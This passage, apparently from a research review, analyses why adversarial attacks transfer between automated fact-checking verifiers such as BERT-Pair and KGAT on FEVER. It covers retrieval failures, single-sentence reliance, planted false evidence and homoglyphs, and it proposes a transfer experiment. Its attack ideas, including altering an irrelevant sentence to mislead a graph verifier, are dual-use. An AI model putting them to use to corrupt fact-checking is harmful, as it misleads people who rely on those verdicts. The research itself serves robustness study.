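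If retrieval explains transfer, attacks should transfer much less when both models receive the same fixed sentences. Retrieval isn't the only reason attacks on claims work, since verifiers given the annotated evidence still lost about 20 points or more on rule-altered claims. But retrieval failures can add substantially to the damage. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that rewrites claims in conversational language, which reduced one document retriever's recall from 90% to 72.2%. Every verifier that depends on that retriever would miss the same pages.

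For camouflaged evidence, the fixed-sentence test is still missing, so the similar losses across encoders under omission attacks could come largely from retrieval.

They could also come from a real loss of information. Both explanations predict that different verifiers will switch to NotEnoughInfo on the same claims, whatever their encoders or training data.

Human readers could help separate the two explanations. They would judge the claim from the altered sentences alone, and the verifiers would then judge it from the same sentences. A verifier's change to NotEnoughInfo would count as an error only if the readers could still tell whether the sentences support or refute the claim. The information explanation doesn't apply to homoglyphs, because the altered sentence looks the same to a person as the original.

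### Verdicts that rest on one sentence

A verifier that reads five sentences may still depend mainly on one. Most FEVER claims can each be settled by a single sentence, and KGAT gives most of its weight to a few nodes. If so, an edit found with a single-sentence surrogate would have a good chance of affecting the sentence KGAT depends on.

This explanation makes different predictions for claims that need two sentences and claims that either of two sentences can settle. Suppose an attack ruins each sentence with probability 0.5, independently. It succeeds 50% of the time if there is one deciding sentence. If the claim needs both sentences, it succeeds whenever it ruins at least one:

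1 − (1 − 0.5)² = 75%

If either sentence is enough to verify the claim, the attack has to ruin both, which happens 25% of the time. A graph could therefore protect a verifier when the evidence is redundant, but a claim that requires a chain of facts may be more vulnerable than one that depends on a single fact.

A study could distinguish these cases by using FEVER's annotations to compare attacks on claims with the same number of retrieved sentences but different evidence sets. If KGAT failed as often on claims with two sufficient sentences as on claims with one, it would be depending on a single sentence even when another would suffice. If it failed less often, the high transfer on ordinary FEVER claims would mostly be due to the dataset.

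The planting attacks provide some support for the idea that verdicts depend on one sentence. A single false sentence reversed many verdicts, although the true evidence still had some effect.

### An experiment that would isolate evidence reasoning

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of evidence reasoning from that of the encoder, but it has no surrogate model. None of the transfer experiments described above used a graph-based verifier as the surrogate. A full test would train BERT-Pair, BERT-Concat, GEAR, KGAT and MLA with the same encoder on the same FEVER claims, including those labelled NotEnoughInfo. For each claim, every model would receive the same five sentences from one retriever, and that list would stay fixed during the attacks.

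Every design would serve as both surrogate and target. Training three copies of each from different random starting points would give 15 models and 210 ordered pairs of different models. Pairs with the same design would provide the baseline that Yuan and colleagues used. If attacks transferred between copies of KGAT 60% of the time, a rate of 58% from BERT-Pair to KGAT would suggest that how a model combines evidence hardly matters, while a rate of 35% would suggest that it matters a great deal.

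The attacks should include altered claims, damaged evidence and planted evidence, with random edits as a control, and people should check the expected verdicts. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a 5-point difference between two transfer rates near 50% takes about 1,600 successful attacks for each rate. This is feasible for automatic attacks because FEVER's development set has 13,332 supported and refuted claims, but checking every edit by hand would be expensive.

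After this first round, the researcher could change the encoder, the training data or the retriever one at a time. If transfer fell sharply after changing only the encoder, that would support the explanation that attacks transfer because the models share an encoder. If it fell after training one model on data with different claim patterns, that would support the explanation that the models learned the same shortcuts. Letting each verifier use its own retriever would show how much of the original transfer depended on shared evidence.

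Using graph-based verifiers as surrogates would also reveal attacks that can't be found with a single-sentence surrogate. For example, an attacker might alter an irrelevant sentence so that it sends a misleading message to the node with the deciding evidence. That could change KGAT's verdict but would not change BERT-Pair's as long as the same sentence still ranked first. Transfer would then be weaker from KGAT to BERT-Pair than in the other direction.
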